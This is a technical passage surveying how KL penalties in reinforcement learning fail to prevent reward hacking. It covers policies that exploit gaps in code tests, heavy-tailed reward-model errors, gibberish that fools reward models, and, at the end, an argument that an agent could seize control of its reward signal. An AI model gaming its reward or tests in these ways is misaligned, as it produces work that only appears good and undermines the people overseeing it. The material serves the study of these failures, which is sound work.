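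The earlier prompt with responses A, B and C shows how this fits with the impossibility theorem. The proxy ranks the responses correctly, yet a small step from the base policy could raise the proxy and lower the true reward by moving probability from B mostly to A, which scores lower. Tilting never does this, because it raises the odds of every response relative to every lower-scoring one. Along the path of tilted policies, the average true reward therefore rises from 0.70 at the base policy to 1.66 at β = 1, and it approaches the maximum of 2 as β goes to zero.

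On the path, the proxy therefore only has to rank responses in the same order as the true reward, and a reward model learns order from human comparisons. This is a much weaker requirement than the theorem's, which says that for the two rewards to be unhackable in the ball, the proxy must also match the relative sizes of the differences in reward between responses.

But the proxy has to order every pair of possible responses correctly, which no learned reward model is likely to do. If it reverses even one pair, the true reward falls from the start for some base policy that puts nearly all its probability on those two responses. For a particular base policy, a few reversals may do no harm as long as the covariance stays positive. At the start of the path, the covariance is positive exactly when the two rewards are positively correlated under the base policy, as in the definition by Laidlaw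 and colleagues. A large enough β then guarantees an improvement, though the correlation alone does not determine how large β must be.

The guarantee also applies only to the exact optimum, which is the tilted policy. A policy whose penalized objective is δ below the maximum has a KL divergence of δ/β nats from the tilted policy. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' average true rewards differ by at most √(δ/(2β)) of the reward's range. For δ = 0.01, this bound grows from 22% of the range at β = 0.1 to 71% at β = 0.01, so a nearly optimal score is weaker evidence that a policy is close to the tilted policy when the penalty is smaller.

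### An overrated response

For example, a prompt might have four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The proxy reward is exactly right for A, B and C but badly wrong for D, which the base policy produces once in a thousand samples.

| Response | Base policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.001 | −5 | 10 |

The two rewards have a correlation of 0.78 under the base policy, so the true reward rises at first. The next table shows the tilted policy as β falls.

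| 1/β | KL from base (nats) | Probability of D | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.6% | 0.75 | 0.656 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 9.4% | 1.70 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 5.96 | 90.5% | 9.15 | −4.42 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.658 when β is 4.2, where the covariance reaches zero. At lower β, D is common enough to make the covariance negative. By β = 2.6, the tilted policy is worse than the base policy, though only 0.12 nats from it.

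These penalties are strong compared with those used in practice. β = 1 in this example corresponds to about 1.4 on the reward scale that Ziegler and colleagues used, roughly 14 times their β for news articles. With their β, the tilted policy would give D nearly every time.

Each policy in the table is the correct Bayesian posterior given the proxy reward as evidence, but that evidence is wrong. At β = 1, the prior odds of D against A are 1 to 499. The proxy multiplies these odds by about 22,000, so the posterior odds are 44 to 1 in favour of D. With the same prior and β, the true reward would have made D even rarer than it is under the prior.

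Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe a general version of the problem. They treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a predictive model, and note that one can condition only on observations, not on the facts behind them. For example, conditioning on a camera showing a diamond in a vault does not rule out that a thief took the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera. A high proxy reward is also an observation, so conditioning on it favours both good responses and bad responses that the reward model scores highly, in proportion to how often the base policy produces each.

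Any policy π that gives every response some probability is the exact optimum for the reward β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses such a reward to steer the update to a chosen target. A proxy with large enough errors can steer it to a harmful policy by accident, so the form of the update does not limit the damage either. Any protection has to come from limits on the proxy's errors relative to β.

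Developers can look for the turning point by having people rate fresh samples from the current policy. The covariance between their ratings and the proxy estimates which way the true reward will move next. But in the example, only about 6 responses in 1,000 are D at β = 5, so a small sample could miss them.

### Pass/fail rewards

Verifiable rewards often take only two values, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Tilting then multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β) and leaves the relative probabilities within the passing and failing groups unchanged. If one passing response is three times as likely as another under the base policy, it remains three times as likely at every β. As β goes to zero, the probability of failing goes to zero, and the tilted policy approaches the base policy conditioned on passing.

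Dymetman derives exact formulas for this case. If the base policy passes with probability A, the tilted policy passes with probability

q = A · exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β))

and its KL divergence from the base policy approaches ln(1/A) without exceeding it. A base policy that passes 30% of the time is therefore never more than 1.2 nats from its tilted policies. The earlier bound for the same pass rate, with β = 0.05, was 14 nats.

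The true reward follows from another short calculation. Let g be the average true reward of the base policy's passing responses and h that of its failing ones. The tilted policy has an average true reward of

q · g + (1 − q) · h

As β falls, q rises and the true reward moves steadily towards g, so on a single prompt it cannot rise and then fall as it did in the four-response example. Every reduction in β raises the true reward if passing responses are better than failing ones on average, and lowers it if they are worse. If the true reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, the limit g is the share of the base policy's passing responses that are good.

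Suppose a base policy passes a set of code tests 20% of the time, and 95% of the passing programs are correct and 5% exploit a gap in the tests. The base policy then exploits the tests 1% of the time, and the optimum does so at most 5% of the time. On a harder problem, the base policy might pass only once in a thousand attempts, and 90% of those passes might be exploits. The optimum then exploits the tests 90% of the time at small β. If the true reward is 1 for a correct program, −1 for an exploit and 0 for an honest failure, the average true reward falls from almost zero under the base policy to −0.8 at the optimum.

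Under a pass/fail reward, the base policy's existing tendencies thus do protect against exploits, but only where honest success is already common compared with exploits. When β is small, a slightly higher pass rate can outweigh this protection. In the easier case, a policy that always exploits the tests is 3.0 nats farther from the base policy than one that keeps the base policy's mixture of passing programs. With β = 0.001, the extra distance adds only 0.003 points of reward to the penalty. A policy that always exploits the tests and always passes therefore scores higher than one that keeps the mixture and passes 99.6% of the time.

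### Averaging over prompts

Training normally uses one β for all prompts. If the policy can adjust to each prompt separately, the true reward changes at a rate equal to the average of the covariances within each prompt. A proxy that ranks the responses to every prompt correctly is therefore still safe along the path, even if it can't compare responses to different prompts.

However, the proxy and the true reward can be highly correlated across prompts even when tilting the policy toward the proxy lowers the true reward. Suppose there are two prompts, each with two equally likely responses. The responses to one prompt have true rewards of 0 and 1, and the responses to the other have 10 and 11, but the proxy swaps the two scores within each prompt. Across all four responses, the correlation between the rewards is 0.98, because both are much higher on one prompt. The tilted policy still gets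 worse on both prompts, because it shifts probability toward the response with the lower true reward.

With a pass/fail reward, pooling the base policy's passing responses across prompts can also overstate how many of the tilted policy's responses will be good. For example, the base policy might pass on an easy prompt 90% of the time, with 99% of those passes good, and on a hard prompt 1% of the time, with 10% of those passes good. If developers pool the passing responses, 98% will be good, since nearly all of them answer the easy prompt. But as β goes to zero, the tilted policy passes on both prompts equally often, so the share of good responses approaches the average of 99% and 10%, or 54.5%.

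The β needed to reach a given pass rate also varies by prompt. Under Dymetman's formulas, reaching 90% takes a β of 0.45 if the base policy passes half the time and 0.23 if it passes one time in ten. The average true reward can therefore rise and then fall as β decreases, even though it moves in only one direction on each prompt. Suppose that on one prompt the base policy passes half the time, always with good answers that have a true reward of 1, and that on another it passes once in a thousand times, always with exploits that have a true reward of −2. If failures have a true reward of 0, the average over the two prompts is 0.25 for the base policy and 0.44 at β = 0.25, but it approaches −0.5 as β goes to zero.

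A real network also shares its parameters between prompts, so it may not be able to give each prompt its own tilted policy. Behavior learned on one prompt can spread to others, and neither calculation covers the resulting policies.

### Whether the optimum or the training loses diversity

Developers see diversity fall in practice. Training on verifiable rewards often raises the number of problems a model solves on the first attempt but lowers the number it solves when allowed many attempts, sometimes below the base model's. Researchers disagree about whether the tilted policy lacks diversity or training fails to reach that policy.

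GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target. They call a target diverse if it gives every high-reward response a high probability. For any two responses,

ln(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = ln(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

With β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two responses that are equally likely under the base policy about 10^43 times as likely as the other. When two responses have equal rewards, their relative likelihood stays the same as under the base policy, so a correct but unusual answer stays unusual however small β is. *SAGE* (2026) likewise criticizes the multiplicative update for neglecting rare correct answers.

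The formula also implies that a rarer, higher-scoring response overtakes a more common one when β falls below the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their base log-probabilities. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the predicted switch was at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between 0.15 and 0.10. In the four-response example, D becomes the most likely response when β falls to about 1.5.

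*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every response keeps a probability above zero at the KL-regularized optimum, and concludes that the optimum cannot collapse. But a probability of 10^−43 is also above zero, so the proof does not rule out near-collapse.

For pass/fail rewards, Dymetman thinks the target is sound because it keeps the base policy's full mixture of passing responses. But a network may be unable to represent this mixture, even though it can easily learn to repeat one passing response. When β is small, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs any loss of variety, so training favours the repetitive policy.

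He demonstrated this with three-token sequences drawn from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence passed if its first and last tokens matched. The trained model chose the last token based only on the middle one, so it could not copy the first token directly. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. Models of the same kind could come much closer to the target, but they did not maximize the penalized objective. A model that could represent the target exactly also collapsed at small β, because early training steps led it towards a single sequence. Starting from a solution found at a larger β greatly reduced this collapse.

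These two explanations are compatible. If rewards are unequal and β is small, the optimum is concentrated, so even perfect training would lose diversity. If rewards are equal, the optimum is as varied as the base policy's passing responses, and any further loss of diversity comes from the network or the training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes this further loss, arguing that the penalty prevents drift from the base policy but still lets the policy settle on one kind of high-reward response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward, and the penalty can only counteract that pressure.

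The loss of diversity matters for hacking because the pass/fail result assumes that the policy keeps the base policy's mixture of passing programs. If 5% of those programs exploit the tests, a policy that collapses onto one program will either always exploit them or never do so. The chance of always exploiting them may be higher than 5%, since one trick that works on many problems could be easier for a network to learn than a separate solution to each. Dymetman's experiment can't settle this, because its check is always correct.

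Some remedies for lost diversity give up part of the base policy's protection. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards for rare high-scoring responses until the optimum gives all high-scoring responses the same probability. They report better quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. But if the check passes an exploit that the base policy uses once in a thousand responses, this change makes it as likely as the most common correct answer.

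Another remedy is to reverse the divergence that training minimizes, which penalizes the policy for missing any part of the target. Dymetman reports two studies in which this direction, or something closer to it, preserved more diversity. Reversing only the penalty is a different change, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that the resulting optimum can be just as concentrated. In a mathematics test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the usual direction of the penalty worked better, probably because the reversed one kept the model's outputs too random.

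## Heavy-tailed reward errors defeat the penalty

The tilted policy exists only if Z, the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, is finite. If the probability of high rewards under the base policy falls too slowly as the reward grows, Z is infinite for every β and the penalized objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while their true reward is about the same as the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

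They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error. Their result depends on how quickly the probability of an error above t shrinks as t grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a. Power laws such as t⁻³ are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, the proxy is usually heavy-tailed too.

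### A high average for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a single heavy-tailed quantity X with a finite average. We can take that average to be zero, since subtracting a constant from every reward changes nothing. Given a constant c and a threshold t larger than c, we raise the total probability of values above t to c/t and lower that of the rest to 1 − c/t, keeping the relative probabilities within each group the same.

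Values above t average more than t, and the rest average less than zero. Each unit of probability that moves to the upper group therefore adds more than t to the average. The amount that moves is c/t − Pr(X > t), so the gain exceeds

t · (c/t − Pr(X > t)) = c − t · Pr(X > t)

Because X has a finite average, t · Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, which leaves a gain of at least c in the limit.

The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

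KL = (c/t) · ln((c/t)/Pr(X > t)) + (1 − c/t) · ln((1 − c/t)/Pr(X ≤ t))

The second term is negative once c/t exceeds Pr(X > t), and the first is at most (c/t) · ln(1/Pr(X > t)). Since the tail is heavy, Pr(X > t) is greater than e^(−at) for large enough t, so the logarithm is less than at and the divergence is less than ac. This holds for every positive a, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows, however large we make the constant c.

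For example, suppose Pr(X > t) = t⁻³ for t above 1, so the mean of X is 1.5, and let c be 10.

| Threshold t | Base probability above t | New probability above t | New average | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

The divergence falls because the extreme values grow faster than the logarithm of the probability ratio. From the second row to the third, the values become a thousand times larger, so the policy can produce them a thousand times less often, while the logarithm rises only from 16 to 30.

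If X is exponentially distributed with mean 1, ln(1/Pr(X > t)) equals t, so the same construction has a KL divergence of about c nats however large t becomes. Tilting the distribution raises the mean to 16.5 with the smallest possible KL divergence, which is 16.5 − 1 − ln 16.5, or 12.7 nats.

### Carrying the result over to language models

The KL penalty compares the probabilities of responses, not of rewards, so the argument needs a further step to apply to language models. In Theorem 3, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of every response that scores above a threshold t by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. Responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the original and reweighted distributions is the same whether it is computed over responses or over rewards.

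A model that writes one token at a time can produce the new distribution exactly. At each step, it gives each possible next token its conditional probability under that distribution, given the text so far. This works because the text so far records every earlier choice and the reward depends only on the finished text.

Such a policy is hard to distinguish from the base policy by reading its output. In the last row of the table, only one response in 100,000 is above the threshold, so someone who reads 1,000 responses has about a 1% chance of seeing one. The policy is easier to detect from logged rewards, where a single score above a million would stand out.

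The true reward does not necessarily fall. Theorem 2 shows that if a quantity is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its average. For instance, if the true reward is normally distributed under the base policy, its average can change by at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations. At 0.0003 nats this is about 0.024 standard deviations, while the proxy in the example rises by 15. Keeping the KL divergence small still limits how far the true reward can fall in this case, but a large gain in proxy reward is not evidence that the true reward has improved.

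That protection disappears if the harm itself is heavy-tailed. Theorem 1 applies to losses as well as rewards, so if the losses from bad responses have the tail t⁻³, a policy 0.0003 nats from the base policy can raise the average loss from 1.5 to 16.5.

### Light-tailed errors independent of the true reward

The penalty works well if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Since the proxy is their sum, the tilt splits into two factors:

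exp(proxy/β) = exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β)

The true reward and the error therefore stay independent under the tilted policy, and the true reward has the same distribution as if training had used it directly with the same β. The error uses up part of the KL budget but does no other harm. If both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a tilted policy 10 nats from the base policy gains 3.2 standard deviations of true reward, compared with 4.5 for a perfect proxy.

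Theorem 4 of the paper states that the average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero if both parts are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper bound. The statement omits independence, but Kwa and colleagues list it as a requirement when they discuss their assumptions.

The theorem also requires an optimum to exist at every small β, and light tails alone don't guarantee one. If the error is exponential with an average of 1, Z is infinite when β is 1 or less, so no optimum exists. As β falls towards 1, the average error and the KL divergence grow without limit, but the average of a normally distributed true reward with a standard deviation of 1 rises by only 1. To rule this out, the error's tail must shrink faster than every exponential, as a normal tail does.

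El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same plateau without a KL penalty. They studied selection that keeps only the options with the highest proxy scores. When the error is exponential and the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. With a power-law error, the true reward rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to its level without selection. If the true reward also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the error has the thinner tail, the proxy becomes more reliable among the highest-scoring options.

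Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that selection should be no stricter than the top 14% when the proxy has a correlation of 0.99, and that selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Restricting the base policy to its top 14% of responses moves it about 2 nats, and restricting it to the top 1% moves it 4.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for selection by a threshold, so the difference between heavy and light tails is not specific to KL divergence.

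### Errors that depend on the true reward

In practice, a reward model's errors are unlikely to be independent of the true reward, because they tend to cluster on particular kinds of response. Light-tailed errors guarantee little without that independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of true reward.

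Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from large errors on mediocre responses, because such errors are far more common than equally large true rewards. As the threshold rises, the average true reward approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because a response with a true reward near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass, and at high thresholds this small advantage dominates. Their conclusion still holds, because the true reward stays bounded, whereas a perfect proxy would raise it indefinitely. As β goes to zero, the average true reward under the tilted policy approaches the same limit.

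A simpler kind of dependence can make the outcome worse than the base policy. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They separate the scores of correct answers from those of incorrect ones. If both are normal, and correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, a larger N helps at first. Eventually the top score nearly always belongs to an incorrect answer. They estimate that the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one when N is about

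exp((difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²))

If correct answers average 1 point more than incorrect ones, and the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones, this is about 7 samples. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.2 instead, it is about 270,000 samples.

The same scores also mislead a KL-penalized optimum. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

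exp(difference in averages/β − difference in variances/(2β²))

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a base policy that is right half the time, the tilted policy is right 60% of the time at β = 1.25. Its accuracy falls to 50% at β = 0.625 and to 6% at β = 0.33. Every distribution is normal, so a test for heavy tails would not detect the problem.

The result can be even worse when the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is heavier where the true reward is lower. In this case, the average true reward falls without limit as selection by the proxy becomes stricter.

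Later work shows that, among heavy-tailed errors, a lighter tail can do more damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze a true reward with an exponential distribution and a power-law error that tends to be large when the true reward is small. Stricter selection drives the true reward to zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Raising the selection threshold tenfold cuts the true reward by a factor of 100 when the error density is proportional to x⁻³, and by a factor of 10,000 when it is proportional to x⁻⁵.

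Dependence between the true reward and the error doesn't cause this harm if the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that selection then keeps raising the true reward as long as the true reward varies more than the error. Tilting a joint normal distribution shifts its averages but leaves its covariances unchanged. So if the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward at the start, the covariance formula for the tilted path implies that the average true reward keeps rising as β increases.

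### Tails of existing reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat. They could not observe the errors directly, but light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed errors could produce such scores only if a heavy tail in the true reward cancelled them out.

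Kwa and colleagues used the Hill estimator, among other tools. It averages the logarithms of the largest values relative to a threshold. For a tail of t⁻ᵃ, the estimate settles near 1/a as the number of included values changes. On Llama's sequences it did not settle, and the scores looked roughly normal. Pythia's scores for random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The estimate was around 0.20 among the higher values, which would correspond to a tail of t⁻⁵, but it fluctuated elsewhere, and one outlier suggested a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's sequences, which come from a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

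Samples of this size give little information about the responses that matter most for a trained policy. A set of 16,000 responses is unlikely to include one that the base policy gives less than once in 16,000 times, yet a policy that always gives that response can be only 9.7 nats from the base policy.

The improbable token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by searching for high scores comes from much further into Starling's tail. It scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses therefore produces a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raises the average reward by only 0.026. (The paper's formulas have two signs wrong, but the results are right.) With the same KL divergence, a policy could produce only the best-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary responses, which would raise the reward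 far more.

Newer reward models can give much more extreme scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for nonsense that scored highly on a reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Two versions of their search averaged 33.6 and 43.8, while answers by GPT-5 averaged 17.5 and random tokens −3.4. They searched without a KL penalty, so the scores show how high the reward can go but not how much KL divergence a penalized policy would need to reach it. If such a text were as improbable as the Starling sequence and the base policy scored as well as GPT-5, using the text would increase the reward net of the KL penalty only for β below about 0.02.

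A reward model can give extreme scores to rare nonsense and still have a light tail on ordinary text. Zhang, Li and colleagues write in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Neither this observation nor the earlier measurements indicate that catastrophic Goodhart explains the reward hacking seen so far. Kwa and colleagues attribute the overoptimization found with ordinary reward models to dependence between the error and the true reward. They expect heavy tails to be more of a concern for future rewards, because many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed.

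### Finite and clipped rewards

A model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Z is therefore finite, and the tilted policy exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a reward is heavy-tailed in practice if it follows a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

If rewards in the power-law example are capped at 1,000, a policy can still reach an average reward of about 16.5 by giving responses with rewards between 500 and 1,000 about 2.3% of the time. This requires a divergence of about 0.33 nats. With the cap, the divergence can no longer go to zero, but it is still a small fraction of the 12.7 nats that the exponential distribution requires.

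A low maximum reward does help, because by Pinsker's inequality the average of a reward with range B can rise by at most B · √(KL/2). A range of 10 therefore allows a gain of at most 0.12 at a KL of 0.0003 nats. Developers can impose a maximum by clipping, which lowers every reward above a ceiling to that ceiling. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate, and that a lower ceiling reduces reward hacking in much the same way.

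Clipping would also fix the earlier four-response example, in which the proxy gave response D a reward of 10 although its true reward was −5. With a ceiling of 2, D ties with C, the best response. The tilted policy then keeps the base policy's 100 to 1 ratio between C and D, and its true reward approaches 1.93 as β goes to zero, compared with −5 under the unclipped proxy. But a ceiling of 3 would still rank D highest, and a ceiling of 1 would give B and C the same proxy reward and limit the true reward to 1.19. Choosing a good ceiling therefore requires some idea of how high true rewards can be.

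If the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, any ceiling on rewards does some harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its rewards were clipped, it would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

The ceiling must also apply to each response separately. If developers instead apply a bounded function to the average reward, a policy can still raise the average of a heavy-tailed proxy arbitrarily high with almost no divergence from the base policy. Once the bounded function is near its maximum, the policy can improve its score mainly by reducing the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues conclude that all nearly optimal policies would have about the same true reward as the base policy.

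### Whether training would find these policies

The theorems show that policies with high proxy reward and tiny divergence exist, but they don't show that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues describe these policies as one family of high-scoring policies among others. They think that with a fixed β, proxy reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case the true reward could grow too.

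Training also has to sample a response before it can reinforce it. At the base policy's rates, a run of two million samples, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, would have about a 0.2% chance of containing a response scoring above the threshold of 1,000 in the power-law example. It would contain about two above the threshold of 100. The policy in the table's first row is therefore a more realistic danger, which raises the average reward to 16.3 for 1.06 nats. Training may, however, reach rarer responses than the base policy's rates suggest, because it shifts probability towards high-scoring ones.

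Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL budget, as in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme each exploit is. Once extreme exploits supply most of the proxy reward, making them rarer would reduce that reward much more than lowering the quality of ordinary answers. Training would therefore sacrifice quality to free up KL budget for more extreme exploits. They argue informally that the policy's true reward would probably end up near the base policy's, but they do not prove it.

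### Penalties that grow with the probability ratio

Replacing KL divergence with a measure that gives more weight to large probability ratios removes the loophole for many heavy-tailed rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues study Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and higher orders penalize large ratios more heavily. For the three policies in the power-law table, the order-2 divergence rises from 9.2 to 11.5 to 18.4 nats as the exploits become rarer and more extreme, while the KL divergence falls.

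Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting any Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in proxy reward, if the probability of a reward above t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws. For a power law with finite variance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to the square root of the χ² divergence times the proxy's standard deviation. Both results bound the proxy reward at a fixed divergence, but neither guarantees that the true reward improves.

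They tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model, with a stronger reward model standing in for the true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the magnitude of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, so it would not affect best-of-N sampling because, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out, no strictly increasing change to the scores does. It did affect training with a penalty. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off.

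The comparison favours the Rényi penalties because all the runs used β = 1. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same coefficient holds the policy closer to its starting point. Some of the added stability may come from a stronger penalty, which a larger β would also give the KL runs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a policy to produce the kind of high-scoring nonsense that Zhang, Huo and colleagues had found. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier than a normal distribution's, and a second reward model's ratings rose and then fell. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced both effects. However, Kwa and colleagues' theorem requires a heavy tail under the base policy, and these scores came from policies in training.

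## When the base policy only imitates the people it learned from

The KL penalty measures distance from the base policy, not from the people whose behaviour the base policy predicts. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference can undo the penalty's protection. If people never take some action, no policy at a finite KL divergence from them takes it either. But an imitator usually gives that action a small positive probability, and reinforcement learning can then make it common with only a limited increase in KL divergence from the imitator.

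### Close to the imitator, infinitely far from the people

Cohen and colleagues call the people's own behaviour the trusted policy, meaning only that one can trust it to avoid the particular outcomes at issue. Their Proposition 1 shows that a policy can be close to an imitator that models the trusted policy well, yet be infinitely far from the trusted policy itself. This is possible because KL divergence, the measure of closeness here, does not obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do obey it, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other.

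Their proof uses a biased coin. Suppose the trusted policy never gives heads, and the imitator gives heads 0.5% of the time. Then

KL(trusted ‖ imitator) = ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005 nats

so the imitator is very accurate by this measure. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it. But this policy sometimes gives heads, which has probability zero under the trusted policy, so KL(policy ‖ trusted) is infinite.

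The result still holds if the trusted policy gives heads very rarely instead of never. If it gave heads once in a billion tosses, a policy that always gives heads would be 20.7 nats from it but only 5.3 nats from the imitator. A limit of 10 nats would exclude the always-heads policy if training measured distance from the trusted policy, but allows it when training measures distance from the imitator.

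Imitation training leaves this gap because its loss is averaged over what people do. Giving a total probability of q to actions people never take raises an imitator's training loss by only about q nats per action. If q is one in a million, the extra loss is about a millionth of a nat, while a policy that always takes one of those actions can have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator. More data in a familiar situation narrows the gap slowly. If the imitator gives an action that never appears in N examples a probability of about 1/N, ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence of a policy that always takes that action.

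Theory about imitation has the same asymmetry. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work bounded the divergence from the expert to the imitator, and adds a bound in the opposite direction. Its imitator mixes the expert's observed choices with a fixed distribution over actions, which gets less weight as the data grows. The new bound includes the divergence of that fixed distribution from the expert. If the fixed distribution covers an action the expert never takes, the bound is infinite for any finite amount of data.

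### A hypothesis the data cannot rule out

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that no real computer can carry out in full. It covers every predictor that a computer program can express and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length of the program in bits. As the imitator observes people's actions, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them well.

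The theorem also requires an event that has not happened before. One of the paper's examples of an event is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. The proof has five steps.

1. Take any program that predicts people's actions. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and from then on follows a policy with nearly the highest possible expected reward.
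2. The variant is longer by at most Δ bits. These bits describe the event, the reward function and a target for the search, plus a constant for code such as a search procedure and Bayes' rule.
3. The variant's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original program.
4. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
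5. Adding up over all programs, the variants hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight when the event happens.

After the event, the imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is never more than Δ · ln 2, and neither is its average, so

KL(reward-maximizing policy ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ bits ≈ 0.69Δ nats

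The theorem as printed has Δ/log 2 on the right. With base-2 logarithms this is Δ bits, as in the proof, but with natural logarithms it is 1.44Δ nats, about twice what the proof gives. The printed bound is still true, but looser than necessary.

The bound does not depend on the number of steps after the event. If Δ is 100 bits, a policy that maximizes reward for a thousand steps or a billion has a KL divergence of at most 69 nats. Until the event occurs, the policy can match the imitator exactly, which uses none of the KL budget.

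The proof does not depend on how the people behaved, so the bound holds even if they would never act this way. But the proof does not show that a high reward is harmful, a claim Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work. They describe a setting in which an agent can get near-maximal reward permanently only by seizing control of its reward signal. If a safe policy could also earn nearly the maximum, the theorem would apply to it too.

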